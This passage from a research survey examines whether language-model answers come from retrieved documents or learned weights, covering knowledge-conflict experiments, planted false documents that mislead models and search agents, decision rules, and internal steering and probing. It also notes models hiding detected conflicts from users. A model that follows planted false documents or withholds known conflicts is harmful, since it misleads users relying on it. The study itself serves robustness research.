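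El Hamdani and colleagues tested the method on 19,137 general questions and on KAMEL, a harder set of 12,200 questions on more specialised subjects. It raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 32.3 to 46.0 percent on the general questions and from 8.7 to 32.0 percent on KAMEL. With the same restriction, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 33.0 percent on the general questions, slightly more than the larger model scored without it.

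The size of these gains is not a direct measure of how many facts the model recovered. A list of possible answers also rules out many wrong ones, as in a multiple-choice exam, so a model with only a vague idea of the answer is more likely to choose it. Asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, the model wrote "marble" when unrestricted and "Tuckahoe marble", the expected answer, when restricted to the list. It may have already known the full name, or it may have picked the only marble on the list that seemed to fit.

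Some facts may be in the weights without ever reaching the output. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what three open models express with what they encode. They gave a model pairs of answers to a question, one correct and one incorrect, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer received the higher score:

K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, incorrect)) / (number of pairs)

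The score S for external knowledge came from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of each answer. The score for internal knowledge came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by a relative 40 percent on average. In some cases, the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, yet the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

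Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, as Davidson and colleagues found with their invented facts, so a high internal score is weaker evidence of knowledge than full recall. The probe also learned from labelled examples and could have picked up general signs of a plausible answer. Still, the result matters for comparisons with documents, because if a page contains a name that the model encodes but never outputs, the open-book score rises and the whole gain is attributed to the page.

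### What happens when the documents arrive

Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on entities of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Without documents, models did much worse on obscure entities, and larger models improved mainly on popular ones. Retrieval helped most with obscure entities and sometimes hurt with popular ones. They therefore had the system search only when an entity's popularity fell below a threshold, which worked better than always searching.

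But a popular entity can have obscure facts. Many people know the manga *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, but fewer could name *Animage*, the magazine that serialised it. Megagon Labs' *Deep Dive with WiTQA* describes a set of 14,837 questions built around this difference. Each question comes with counts of how often the entity appears in Wikipedia and how often it appears together with the relation being asked about, such as "published in". Each also has a passage that contains the answer. A tester can give the model this passage directly to separate failures of reading from failures of search.

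Language models recalled frequently mentioned facts well, and the larger models answered questions about these facts better without retrieval, because the retriever's mistakes lowered accuracy more than its successes raised it. For rare facts about little-known entities, retrieval was consistently more accurate than recall. For rare facts about famous entities, GPT-4 had difficulty recalling the fact, and the retriever had difficulty finding it because so many passages mention a famous entity for other reasons. Choosing whether to retrieve based on how often the entity and the fact are mentioned raised accuracy by up to 10.1 percent.

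The pattern fits the threshold derived earlier, where searching for a famous fact helps only if the search almost always succeeds. However, the tests are old and do not show where the threshold is for current systems. Models have since learned more, which makes searching less useful for moderately famous facts, but better retrievers have the opposite effect.

The PopQA and WiTQA experiments used short answers and Wikipedia searches. In *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers with and without live web search. They held multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code, required the models to cite sources, and checked whether each source supported the claim. Web search reduced unsupported claims, but the best combination they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30 percent. That rate counts unsupported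 claims, so it can't be compared with the AA-Omniscience figures. It also includes cases where the model finds a real source but attributes to it something the source doesn't contain, an error that a closed-book test can't reveal.

### Gains that hide losses

A rise in the average score can conceal many questions that retrieval made worse. Suppose two systems each answer the same 20 questions, first without documents and then with them. The numbers here are invented:

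| Without documents → with documents | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 10 | 7 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong → right | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong → wrong | 6 | 3 |

With documents, both systems improve from 10 right answers to 14. System A gains four right answers and loses none, while system B gains seven and loses three. Searching only when the documents help would leave system A at 14 but bring system B to 17. System B therefore has more to gain from learning when not to search, and reporting only the totals would hide this.

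In the PopQA experiments, adding a retrieved passage turned right answers into wrong ones on about 10 percent of questions for one version of GPT-3, mostly where the retriever had picked a poor passage. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example of such an error. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics, a system retrieved a passage that described an Israeli teenager, Yuval Katzenelson, as a "first prize winner" in 2012. The model named Katzenelson instead of Wilhelm Röntgen.

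Some changes between the two runs are noise. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. If documents made no real difference, gains and losses would be equally likely. System B had seven gains in ten changes, and chance alone would produce seven or more about 17 percent of the time. With 200 questions and the same proportions, there would be 70 gains and 30 losses, and the probability of at least 70 gains by chance would be about 1 in 25,000. A tester can also run the closed-book half twice and count how many answers change. Only losses beyond that number can be attributed to the documents.

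### When the documents don't contain the answer

RAG correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This is an example of a parametric answer rate, a rough measure of how often a model can answer from its weights when retrieval fails.

Park and Lee measured the same share for newer models. They retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question and looked for the answer string in each. All five lacked it for 32 percent of the questions in Natural Questions and 24 percent of those in the quiz set TriviaQA. They had told the models to respond "unanswerable" if they could not find an answer in the documents. On the questions where retrieval had failed, five of the models responded as follows:

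| Model | Natural Questions: "unanswerable" | Natural Questions: right | TriviaQA: "unanswerable" | TriviaQA: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral (7B) | 11.0% | 4.7% | 13.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemma (7B) | 52.4% | 0.1% | 58.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 17.4% | 2.9% | 17.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.1% | 2.0% | 38.9% | 8.1% |

The remaining answers were wrong. For the smaller Llama 2, that was about 96 percent of the responses on Natural Questions.

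The instruction to say "unanswerable" lowers the parametric answer rate, because a model that follows it perfectly scores zero even if its weights contain the answers. Gemma's 0.1 percent may reflect a tendency to respond "unanswerable" as much as a lack of knowledge in its weights, since it also gave that response to 29 percent of the Natural Questions items for which a passage did contain the answer, compared with 0.7 percent for Llama 2. RAG had no such instruction, which is one reason its 11.8 percent is not directly comparable with these figures.

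The parametric answer rate also does not estimate how much a model knows in general, because the questions on which retrieval fails are not a random sample. In the counts by Sun and colleagues from the previous section, LLaMA 2 without documents could answer 8.8 percent of the Natural Questions items for which the passages contained the answer, but only 3.1 percent of those for which they did not. Facts that are hard to find are often the ones that few people write about, and a model is less likely to have learned them.

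Searching for the answer string is also a crude way to decide whether the documents are useful. A passage may give the answer in other words, or contain the right name in a sentence about something else. The string itself may be wrong. Park and Lee's example has "Cleveland" as the expected answer for the largest city in Ohio, although Columbus has a larger population. A model that answered "Columbus" from its weights would be marked wrong, and a passage that gave the same answer would count as useless.

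Instead of a string search, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, used a language model to judge whether the retrieved text held enough information for a definite answer to the question. This needs no answer key, so it can be done while a system is in use. They then split each model's results by whether the context was sufficient, which separates wrong answers where the model failed to use the documents from those where retrieval had first failed to supply enough information.

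The larger models in the study, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was not. Smaller models made mistakes or declined even with sufficient context. Insufficient documents could be worse than none. Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2 percent of questions with no documents and to 66.1 percent with insufficient ones, apparently because the documents made it more likely to answer. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested became more likely to refuse instead, so the effect evidently depends on the model and on how close the documents come to the topic.

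Models also gave many correct answers when the context was insufficient, but they didn't recall all of these from their weights. A model can guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. On a question that takes two steps, the documents may supply one fact and the weights the other. For example, if the question asks how old Peru's president is, a page may name the president without giving an age, and the model may remember the year of birth.

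### What a correct open-book answer leaves open

Comparing runs with and without documents can show how much documents help a system on average, but not where a particular correct answer came from. A model that is right in both runs may have taken the answer from the documents when it had them, or produced it from its weights both times.

If a model answers wrongly without a document and correctly with it, that is better evidence that the answer came from the document. But the document may only have helped the model recall something already in its weights, as happened with the title of Hemingway's novel, or the change may be chance. The inference is safest for facts that the weights cannot contain, such as the result of a match played after the training data ends, provided the answer is hard to guess. For older facts, the tester needs a document whose answer differs from the one in the weights,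 so that the response shows which one the model used.

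## Giving the model documents that contradict what it learned

A knowledge conflict occurs when a supplied document and the model's weights give different answers to the same question. To create one, researchers ask a model a question without documents, note its answer, and then ask again with a document that gives a different answer.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the highest daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for adults with agitation. Without a document, it answered 20 milligrams. The correct answer, according to the medical reference site that supplied the question, was 30. The researchers then gave GPT-4o an excerpt from the site, either unaltered or with a different dose:

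| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected its mistake when given the accurate document, but it also accepted a dose 50% above the real maximum. When the document's figure was much too low or too high, the model repeated its original answer, which was also wrong. Testing only the 300-milligram version would have suggested that the model relies on its weights, while testing only the 45-milligram version would have suggested that it relies on documents.

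### From swapped names to whole passages

In early experiments, models often ignored the document. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that replaces every mention of the answer in a passage with another name, usually of the same type. One question asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. The program had changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the American declaration of war, but the model still answered "Germany".

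The model was a version of T5 that the researchers had trained to answer Natural Questions from a retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly with the unaltered passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that match neither, although these were common. It was 29.5 percent on questions that T5 had seen in training and 1.5 percent on questions whose answers did not appear in the training set. The second figure is hard to interpret because T5 had only shown that it could read those answers from a passage, and if its weights never held them, there was no conflict to resolve. Later researchers avoided this problem by first asking the question closed-book.

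On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15 percent for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion. T5 also relied more on memory if the passages it had trained with were often irrelevant. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were unconvincing. Swapping one name can produce a sentence like "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", in which the other details still describe Washington. So they had ChatGPT write a complete new passage supporting the false answer.

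The researchers also checked that each model's original answer was firm. The model first answered without documents and explained its answer. They then gave it this explanation as a document, asked again, and discarded the question if the answer changed. In PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, this removed 2.3 percent of the questions for the largest Llama 2 and 16.6 percent for Vicuna-33B. A separate program checked that each passage supported the corresponding answer. In the main test, the models chose between their own answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

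The models still resisted passages with a swapped name, but they usually accepted the coherent ones. Their behaviour changed again when some of the evidence supported their original answer. The percentages below show how often a model kept that answer on PopQA, leaving out "uncertain" responses:

| Supporting passages | Opposing passages | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.9% | 3.7% |
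| 1 | 2 | 50.3% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 75.4% | 63.3% |

When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its answer and two opposing it, it kept its answer half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It may also have happened because the supporting passage was often the model's own explanation from the closed-book round, and a model may be more likely to accept its own wording.

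The effect of passage order depended on the model. Google's PaLM 2 kept its answer 38.6 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2 percent when the opposing one did, while GPT-4's rate hardly changed. A newer study, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), also found that models changed their answers less often when they had evidence on both sides. The models it tested were less likely to switch when the confirming evidence came first, the reverse of PaLM 2's pattern.

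### Confidence and plausibility

A model can do well on a test that contains only false documents by ignoring every document. ClashEval therefore includes both kinds of conflict, those where the model is right and the document wrong, and those where the document is right and the model wrong. Its more than 1,200 questions cover drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. The two error rates were:

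| Model | Followed the document when only its own answer was right | Kept its own answer when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

These 2024 models all followed false documents far more often than they ignored correct ones, but Claude Opus followed false documents half as often as GPT-4o.

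Models were somewhat less likely to follow a document when they were more confident in their closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model had given to the words of that answer. For every ten-point rise in this probability, the share of responses that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and the subject. A model could still follow the document even when it had been confident in its own answer.

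Plausibility also affected whether a model accepted a document's answer. When asked where a man named Ivan Rybovalov was born (correct answer: Simferopol), GPT-4o accepted a document that gave Sevastopol, another city in Crimea, but not one that gave "Simpsonsopolis". *MillStone* (2025) summarises a similar finding from ConflictBank, a large 2024 dataset of conflicts, that reasonable-looking conflicts confuse models more than explicit factual errors do.

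A false document can thus move a fact outside the system's effective boundary while the weights still hold it. Such a fact is what *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* calls prompt-sensitive known knowledge. In the formula for the whole system, false documents lower p₂, the chance of a correct answer when the search has missed the answer. On the ClashEval questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly without a document, it gave the right answer only 33 percent of the time when the document was wrong.

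### Current models and search agents

Models from 2026 still tend to follow plausible false documents. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on advanced questions about health, psychology and economics. They used only the 86 questions that every model answered correctly in at least 80 percent of closed-book attempts. When given an encyclopedia-style article supporting a wrong option, the models chose that option in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. The models resisted the false claims best on FaithEval, an older test where those claims are openly absurd.

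Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the article contradicted what the model had learned. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so the user might never learn of it.

Luo and colleagues also placed false documents inside everyday requests. In one example, the user wants help updating an emergency department's protocol for stab wounds to the chest. The patient in the underlying question needs pericardiocentesis, which drains the sac around the heart, but the document recommends thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. Across all these requests, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. The models, not medical experts, scored the documents' plausibility.

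The text a reasoning model writes before answering is a poor guide to whether its answer came from the document or its weights. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models, some with built-in reasoning, false documents about 200 PopQA facts. One document described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, as a politician. In one version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this, suggesting that there might be another man of that name. In another version, when told to answer from its own knowledge, it rejected the claim. Both times, it listed the same three facts in its reasoning: Seki was an astronomer, had helped discover a comet and taught the guitar.

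In 71 pairs, the same model reached opposite decisions on the same question. The average similarity in meaning between the two pieces of reasoning was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the decisions matched and 0.140 for unrelated questions. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its decision.

Search agents can look for more evidence when sources disagree, but they do not always resolve the conflict. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave several agents questions with two passages each. An agent running on GPT-5 got 58.4 percent right when both passages supported the correct answer and 3.2 percent when they contradicted each other. Every other agent with results on this test also lost more than 30 percentage points. The agreeing passages gave the answer away, so the drop reflects the loss of that help as well as the contradiction.

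The same researchers looked at questions from three harder sets of tasks, MoNaCo, BrowseComp and GAIA, where the underlying model had started with a confident but wrong answer that a good search should have corrected. On MoNaCo, the GPT-5 agent scored 30.1 percent on these questions and 50.2 percent on others. On BrowseComp, it did about equally well on both groups. On GAIA, a small Qwen agent did better on the questions where it had started out wrong. The groups contained different questions, so some may have been harder than others. These results do not show that a wrong belief generally stops an agent from finding the right answer.

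*DRNOISE* (2026) found that a single plausible false document could mislead agents carrying out long research tasks, sometimes even after they had retrieved decisive evidence against it. Stronger checking and easier access to accurate evidence recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance.

### Two opposite failures

A system can fail by following a false document or by ignoring a correct one. In May 2024, Google's search engine displayed advice to put glue on pizza, which came from a joke on a forum. A system with the opposite fault, if asked who Peru's president is, would still name the previous president even when its context included a page about the new one.

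Ignoring correct documents was much rarer in ClashEval than following false ones, but which failure causes more errors depends on how often documents are right. Consider only conflicts in which either GPT-4o or the document is right. At the rates in the table, the two failures cause about the same number of errors if the document is right in 94 percent of these conflicts. Above that, ignoring correct documents causes more errors.

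Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no fixed preference for one source avoids both failures. They score a system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Let π be the share of documents that are right, and φ any policy that does not take π into account. Its expected score is:

S_φ(π) = π · S_φ(1) + (1 − π) · S_φ(0)

S_φ(1) is the policy's score when every document is right, and S_φ(0) is its score when every document is wrong. Between these, the score changes linearly with π, the share of documents that are right. For conflicts in which exactly one source is right, always following the document scores 2π − 1, which is 0.8 if 90 percent of the documents are right and −0.6 if 20 percent are. Always keeping the model's own answer scores −0.8 and 0.6 in those two cases, and choosing at random scores zero in both. A system that knows π can switch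 to the better policy, and it can improve on that by using evidence about the particular question.

A method called AdaCAD compares the model's predictions with and without the document, and pushes the answer further towards the document the more they differ. But the size of the difference does not show whether the model or the document is wrong. Pham Van and Tran tested AdaCAD with Llama 3.1 on false documents, and its average measure of disagreement was 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it did not. On questions that the model could answer alone, it gave wrong answers to 69.7 percent with AdaCAD and 19.9 percent without it.

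A better decision needs both an estimate of how reliable the documents generally are and evidence about the question at hand. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(document right | E) / P(model right | E) = (ρ_c / ρ_m) × P(E | document right) / P(E | model right)

Here ρ_c and ρ_m are the shares of conflicts in which the document and the model are right, and E is the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that documents are right in 75 percent of conflicts and the model in the rest, so the odds are 3 to 1 for the document. The model then gives the same closed-book answer six times in a row, which happens six times as often when the model is right as when the document is. The odds become 3 × 1/6, or 1 to 2, so the system should keep the model's answer. If documents were right in 95 percent of conflicts, the same evidence would leave odds of about 3 to 1 for the document, and the system should follow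 the document.

Pham Van and Tran built a system on this principle and compared it with existing methods on questions where they changed only the supplied facts. They scored each method by subtracting wrong answers from right ones per hundred questions. With a Qwen model, methods that followed the context scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Over all conditions, the new system scored 45.3 and the best existing method 29.4. However, the researchers had set π to the true share of right contexts, which the operator of a real system would have to estimate. With Llama on ClashEval, where 89 percent of the documents were false, a method that ignored documents did better than the new system. On the unaltered documents, that method did 53.9 points worse than the new system.

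Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a simpler method, which keeps the answer in which the model is more confident relative to its usual level. The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. Errors from following false documents fell from 30.4 to 10.7 percent, while errors from ignoring correct ones rose from 2.1 to 8.5 percent. The starting error rates are half of those in the table above, apparently because they are calculated over both kinds of conflict together.

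### Whether planted documents are a fair test

Planted documents often read less naturally than real ones. Longpre and colleagues graded their own passages and judged 84 percent of those with an ordinary swapped name fluent, compared with 98 percent of the originals. Automatic question writing also introduces errors. One ClashEval item gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres in speed skating, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres per hour.

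Altered documents may also be harder to reason about. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in factual documents with invented ones. Accuracy fell until about half the names were invented and then partly recovered, so documents that mixed real and invented names were harder than wholly fictional ones. Planted documents usually also mix true and altered facts. Some wrong answers may therefore occur because the model had trouble reasoning about the document, not because it favored what it had learned in training.

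Models seem to update more readily when the document contradicting them is real rather than invented. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) replaced invented passages with real documents that corrected the model. According to the summary in *BlindToChange* (2026), models updated more often than earlier work had reported, but were less likely to do so if their old wrong answer appeared somewhere in the context. Longpre and colleagues' program removed every mention of the original answer, so their test could not show this effect. The effect probably matters on the real web, because a page about a new president is likely to mention the old one.

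Retrieved pages also rarely contradict the model as clearly as planted ones do. In tests on real search results, *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found that half of the retrieved texts took no clear position or contained too little information. Pages can also disagree without either being false. Park and Lee cite two retrieved passages on the size of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, which had 14 members in May 2017 and 15 in June 2018. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), researchers collected the top ten Google results for each query and had people label the type of conflict, if any. For example, their categories separate conflicting opinions from answers that complement each other.

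Instructions can determine whether a model follows a document. When Jeripity Venkata told the eight models to answer only from the document, they followed the false document in 95 to 99 percent of cases and never gave the correct answer. This shows that they followed the instruction, but not that they treated the document as true. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed documents less often when told to use its own judgement than when told to keep strictly to the text. Percentages from studies with different instructions are therefore not comparable. Xie and colleagues' models may have accepted coherent passages so readily partly because the instructions pointed them to the passage.

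A more basic objection is that a conflict shows which source prevails when the two disagree, not which one the model uses when they agree. A model that follows 95 percent of contradicting documents has not necessarily taken 95 percent of its other answers from documents. A model can also combine the two sources, as happened with the Hemingway title. Without a document, GPT-4o said Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. With the "Simpsonsopolis" document, it gave the correct answer, Simferopol, which matched neither its earlier answer nor the document. The joke name seems to have helped it recall the real one.

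The reply to this objection is that an answer can reveal its source only if the weights and the retrieved documents would have led to different answers. Someone who sees only the output can therefore tell the sources apart only when they conflict or when the question is about events after the training cutoff.

Applying the result to cases where the document and the weights agree still requires assuming that the model relies on each source to the same degree as when they conflict. The ClashEval results give this some support. Models followed the document more often as its false value came closer to their own answer, which suggests that they also rely heavily on documents that agree with them. But when the two values are the same, any answer that matches the document also matches the weights, so only evidence from inside the model can show which source it used.

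## Finding the source of an answer inside the model

Researchers look for evidence of an answer's source in the model's internal computations, either by measuring them or by altering them.

### The parts and the methods

A language model keeps a hidden state for each token in the context, a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Each layer adds two things to it:

x_new = x_old + a + m

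Here, a comes from the attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head assigns every earlier token a weight that sets how much information it takes from that token. The second addition, m, comes from the feed-forward layer, which holds much of what the model has learned about people and things. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every possible next word. Because the additions are summed, researchers can estimate how much each head or feed-forward layer raised a particular word's score.

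The model also stores a key and a value for every token at every layer. A head compares the current token with the keys to set its attention weights, then uses those weights to combine the values. This key-value cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole context for each new token. Its entries depend on the preceding text, so the same question produces different entries when it follows different documents.

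Researchers use three methods to connect these parts to the source of an answer. In a causal intervention, they change or switch off one part and check whether the output changes. In steering, they add a fixed vector to the model's hidden states to push it towards one behaviour. In probing, they train a small classifier to predict the source from the hidden states, without changing the model. A probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the answer, so interventions give better evidence about causes.

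### Copying against recall

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can finish the sentence by copying "Google" or by recalling "Apple". The smallest version of GPT-2 scored the false word above the true one in 96 percent of 10,000 prompts.

In GPT-2's early layers, the true answer, "Apple", was most visible in the hidden state of the subject, "iPhone", and the false answer in that of the word "Google". Attention heads then carried both answers to the end of the prompt, where the false one became stronger after the fifth layer. The most active heads all attended to "Google", whichever answer they favoured. Those that favoured the true answer mainly lowered the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention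 that a few of these heads gave to "Google", the share of true answers rose to about 50 percent in both GPT-2 and the larger Pythia.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* that these heads suppress copying of any kind, although they look like a mechanism for rejecting falsehoods. The researchers replaced the false statement in each prompt with a true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Strengthening the heads then made GPT-2 less accurate. It gave the true answer less than 90 percent of the time when they multiplied the weights by five, and less than 70 percent when they multiplied them by ten.

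Some of the apparent recall was also copying from elsewhere in the prompt. In 62 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the true answer, just as "Microsoft Windows" contains the name of its developer. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71 percent of these prompts but in only 23 percent of the others. The gap was much smaller for Pythia, which suggests that Pythia recalled more of its answers.

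*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reports another problem with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2's top prediction was right for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. In the rest, the false statement was competing with a fact that GPT-2 may not have known. The main findings held after Dotsinski and colleagues removed these prompts. However, the heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Rewording the second sentence as a question ("What company developed iPhone?") also markedly lowered the score of the false word. Some of the copying in the original test therefore came from completing a repeated sentence, which is unlike reading a retrieved page to answer a question.

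The role of an attention head can also depend on the topic. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia that favoured the copied answer for places and the true answer for languages. Its average effect across all prompts was close to zero, so a search for influential heads could easily miss it.

Even within a single answer, the heads that copy text change from word to word. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a sentence hidden in a long text. They counted a head as copying if the token it weighted most was in the hidden sentence and was the token the model wrote next. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads met this test at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. From one token to the next, the overlap between the sets of copying heads (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged only 0.28. Switching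 off the heads that were copying at each step did far more damage than switching off the same number of heads that copy most often on average. Monitoring a short, fixed list of heads would therefore miss much of the copying.

### Relevance first, then copying

A model that copied from every document would be useless when the retriever returned the wrong page. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* examines how Atlas, which its developers trained together with a retriever, decides whether to copy. For the question "What is the capital of Sweden?", small changes to the document had large effects:

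| What the document stated | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became Italy's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Milan has been the capital since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan has been well known since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |
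| Milan has been well known in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |

Atlas's test of relevance was crude, at least in this example. It ignored Milan when the sentence was about Italy or named no country, but accepted Milan with near certainty when the sentence mentioned Sweden, even though that sentence said nothing about capitals.

To locate that test inside the model, Farahani and Johansson used causal mediation analysis. They took questions that Atlas could answer correctly both with and without a document, and put a false answer in the document. They measured the model's preference as:

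Y = log [ P(false answer) / P(true answer) ]

They then added noise to the words for the subject ("Sweden") or the relation ("capital of"), which made the model less likely to copy. Finally, they ran the model again with the same noise but restored the hidden state of one token at one layer to its value from the undisturbed run. How much Y recovered showed how much that state contributed to the model's use of the document.

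In the early layers, the states of the subject and the relation had the most influence, and their effects were about equal on average. In later layers, the influence shifted to the answer in the document. Farahani and Johansson conclude that Atlas first determines whether a document is relevant and then copies the answer from it. Most of their documents were single sentences built from templates, although a smaller test with pages from Atlas's own retriever gave similar results. Because Atlas was trained with a retriever, an ordinary language model with documents pasted into its context may determine relevance differently.

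### Pushing a model from one source to the other

If the choice between copying and recall depends on an identifiable internal state, changing that state should change the answer. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) tested this on three ordinary language models: Gemma2-2B and T5Gemma-2B, with about 2 billion parameters each, and OLMo-2, with 1 billion.

They first collected 7,642 examples covering 27 relations, such as the continent a place is on or the city where a person died. Each came with two short contexts, one relevant and one irrelevant, that contained the same wrong answer. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant context placed the ridge in the Americas. The irrelevant one mentioned the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The contexts were similar in length, so the main difference was whether the wrong answer appeared as a claim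 about the ridge.

The researchers recorded the hidden states for both kinds of context and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(h | irrelevant context) − mean(h | relevant context)

They then added a multiple of this vector to the hidden states at a chosen layer while the model processed a new question:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α makes a relevant document look more like an irrelevant one inside the model, which should push the model towards recall, while a negative α should push it towards copying. Farahani and colleagues tested both directions on questions from PopQA and EntityQuestions, another set of simple questions about entities. To test recall, they gave the model a false but authoritative-sounding statement that it would normally copy. To test copying, they put the wrong answer in a vague sentence that the model would normally ignore.

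The best results came with α at +30 for recall and −3 for copying. The table shows the highest share of answers that matched the target, which was the true answer for recall and the one in the context for copying:

| Model | Recall, PopQA | Recall, EntityQuestions | Copying, PopQA | Copying, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 53% | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 74% | 46% | 39% |
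| OLMo-2 (1B) | 25% | 36% | 15% | 17% |

Before steering, the models almost never gave the true answer in the recall test. Some of the figures are uncertain. Elsewhere in the same work, Gemma2's recall on EntityQuestions is 42 percent, and T5Gemma's copying score on PopQA is 54 percent.

Although the success rates in the table are higher for recall, Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce because it required less intervention. Copying needed a tenth of the steering strength, barely affected fluency, and could be induced at the subject, at the wrong answer in the context or at the last token of the prompt. The stronger steering needed for recall made the output less fluent and worked only at the wrong answer in the context. Steering at the other two positions reduced copying without restoring the true answer. At a strength of 100 in either direction, the quality of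 the text collapsed.

The attention weights suggest a reason for the difference. When steering restored recall in Gemma2, the heads gave less weight to the wrong answer in later layers and more to the subject of the question, and the true answer then overtook the copied one. Restoring recall therefore means interrupting the copying while it is under way. By the last token it is too late, because the model has already taken the document's answer.

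The instructions may explain part of this asymmetry. Farahani and colleagues told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use their own knowledge only if it was absent or unclear. This made copying the default, and the researchers acknowledge that a different prompt might produce a different vector. The weak results for OLMo-2 also don't establish how the effect depends on model size, because OLMo-2 differs from the other models in family as well as size.

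### Reading the source with a probe

Steering can change which source a model uses, but it doesn't identify the source of an answer produced without intervention. A probe could, if trained on answers whose source is certain. Many earlier probes were trained on knowledge conflicts, where the document and the weights support different answers, so the model's answer reveals its source. Such a probe might detect the conflict itself and fail when the document and the weights agree.

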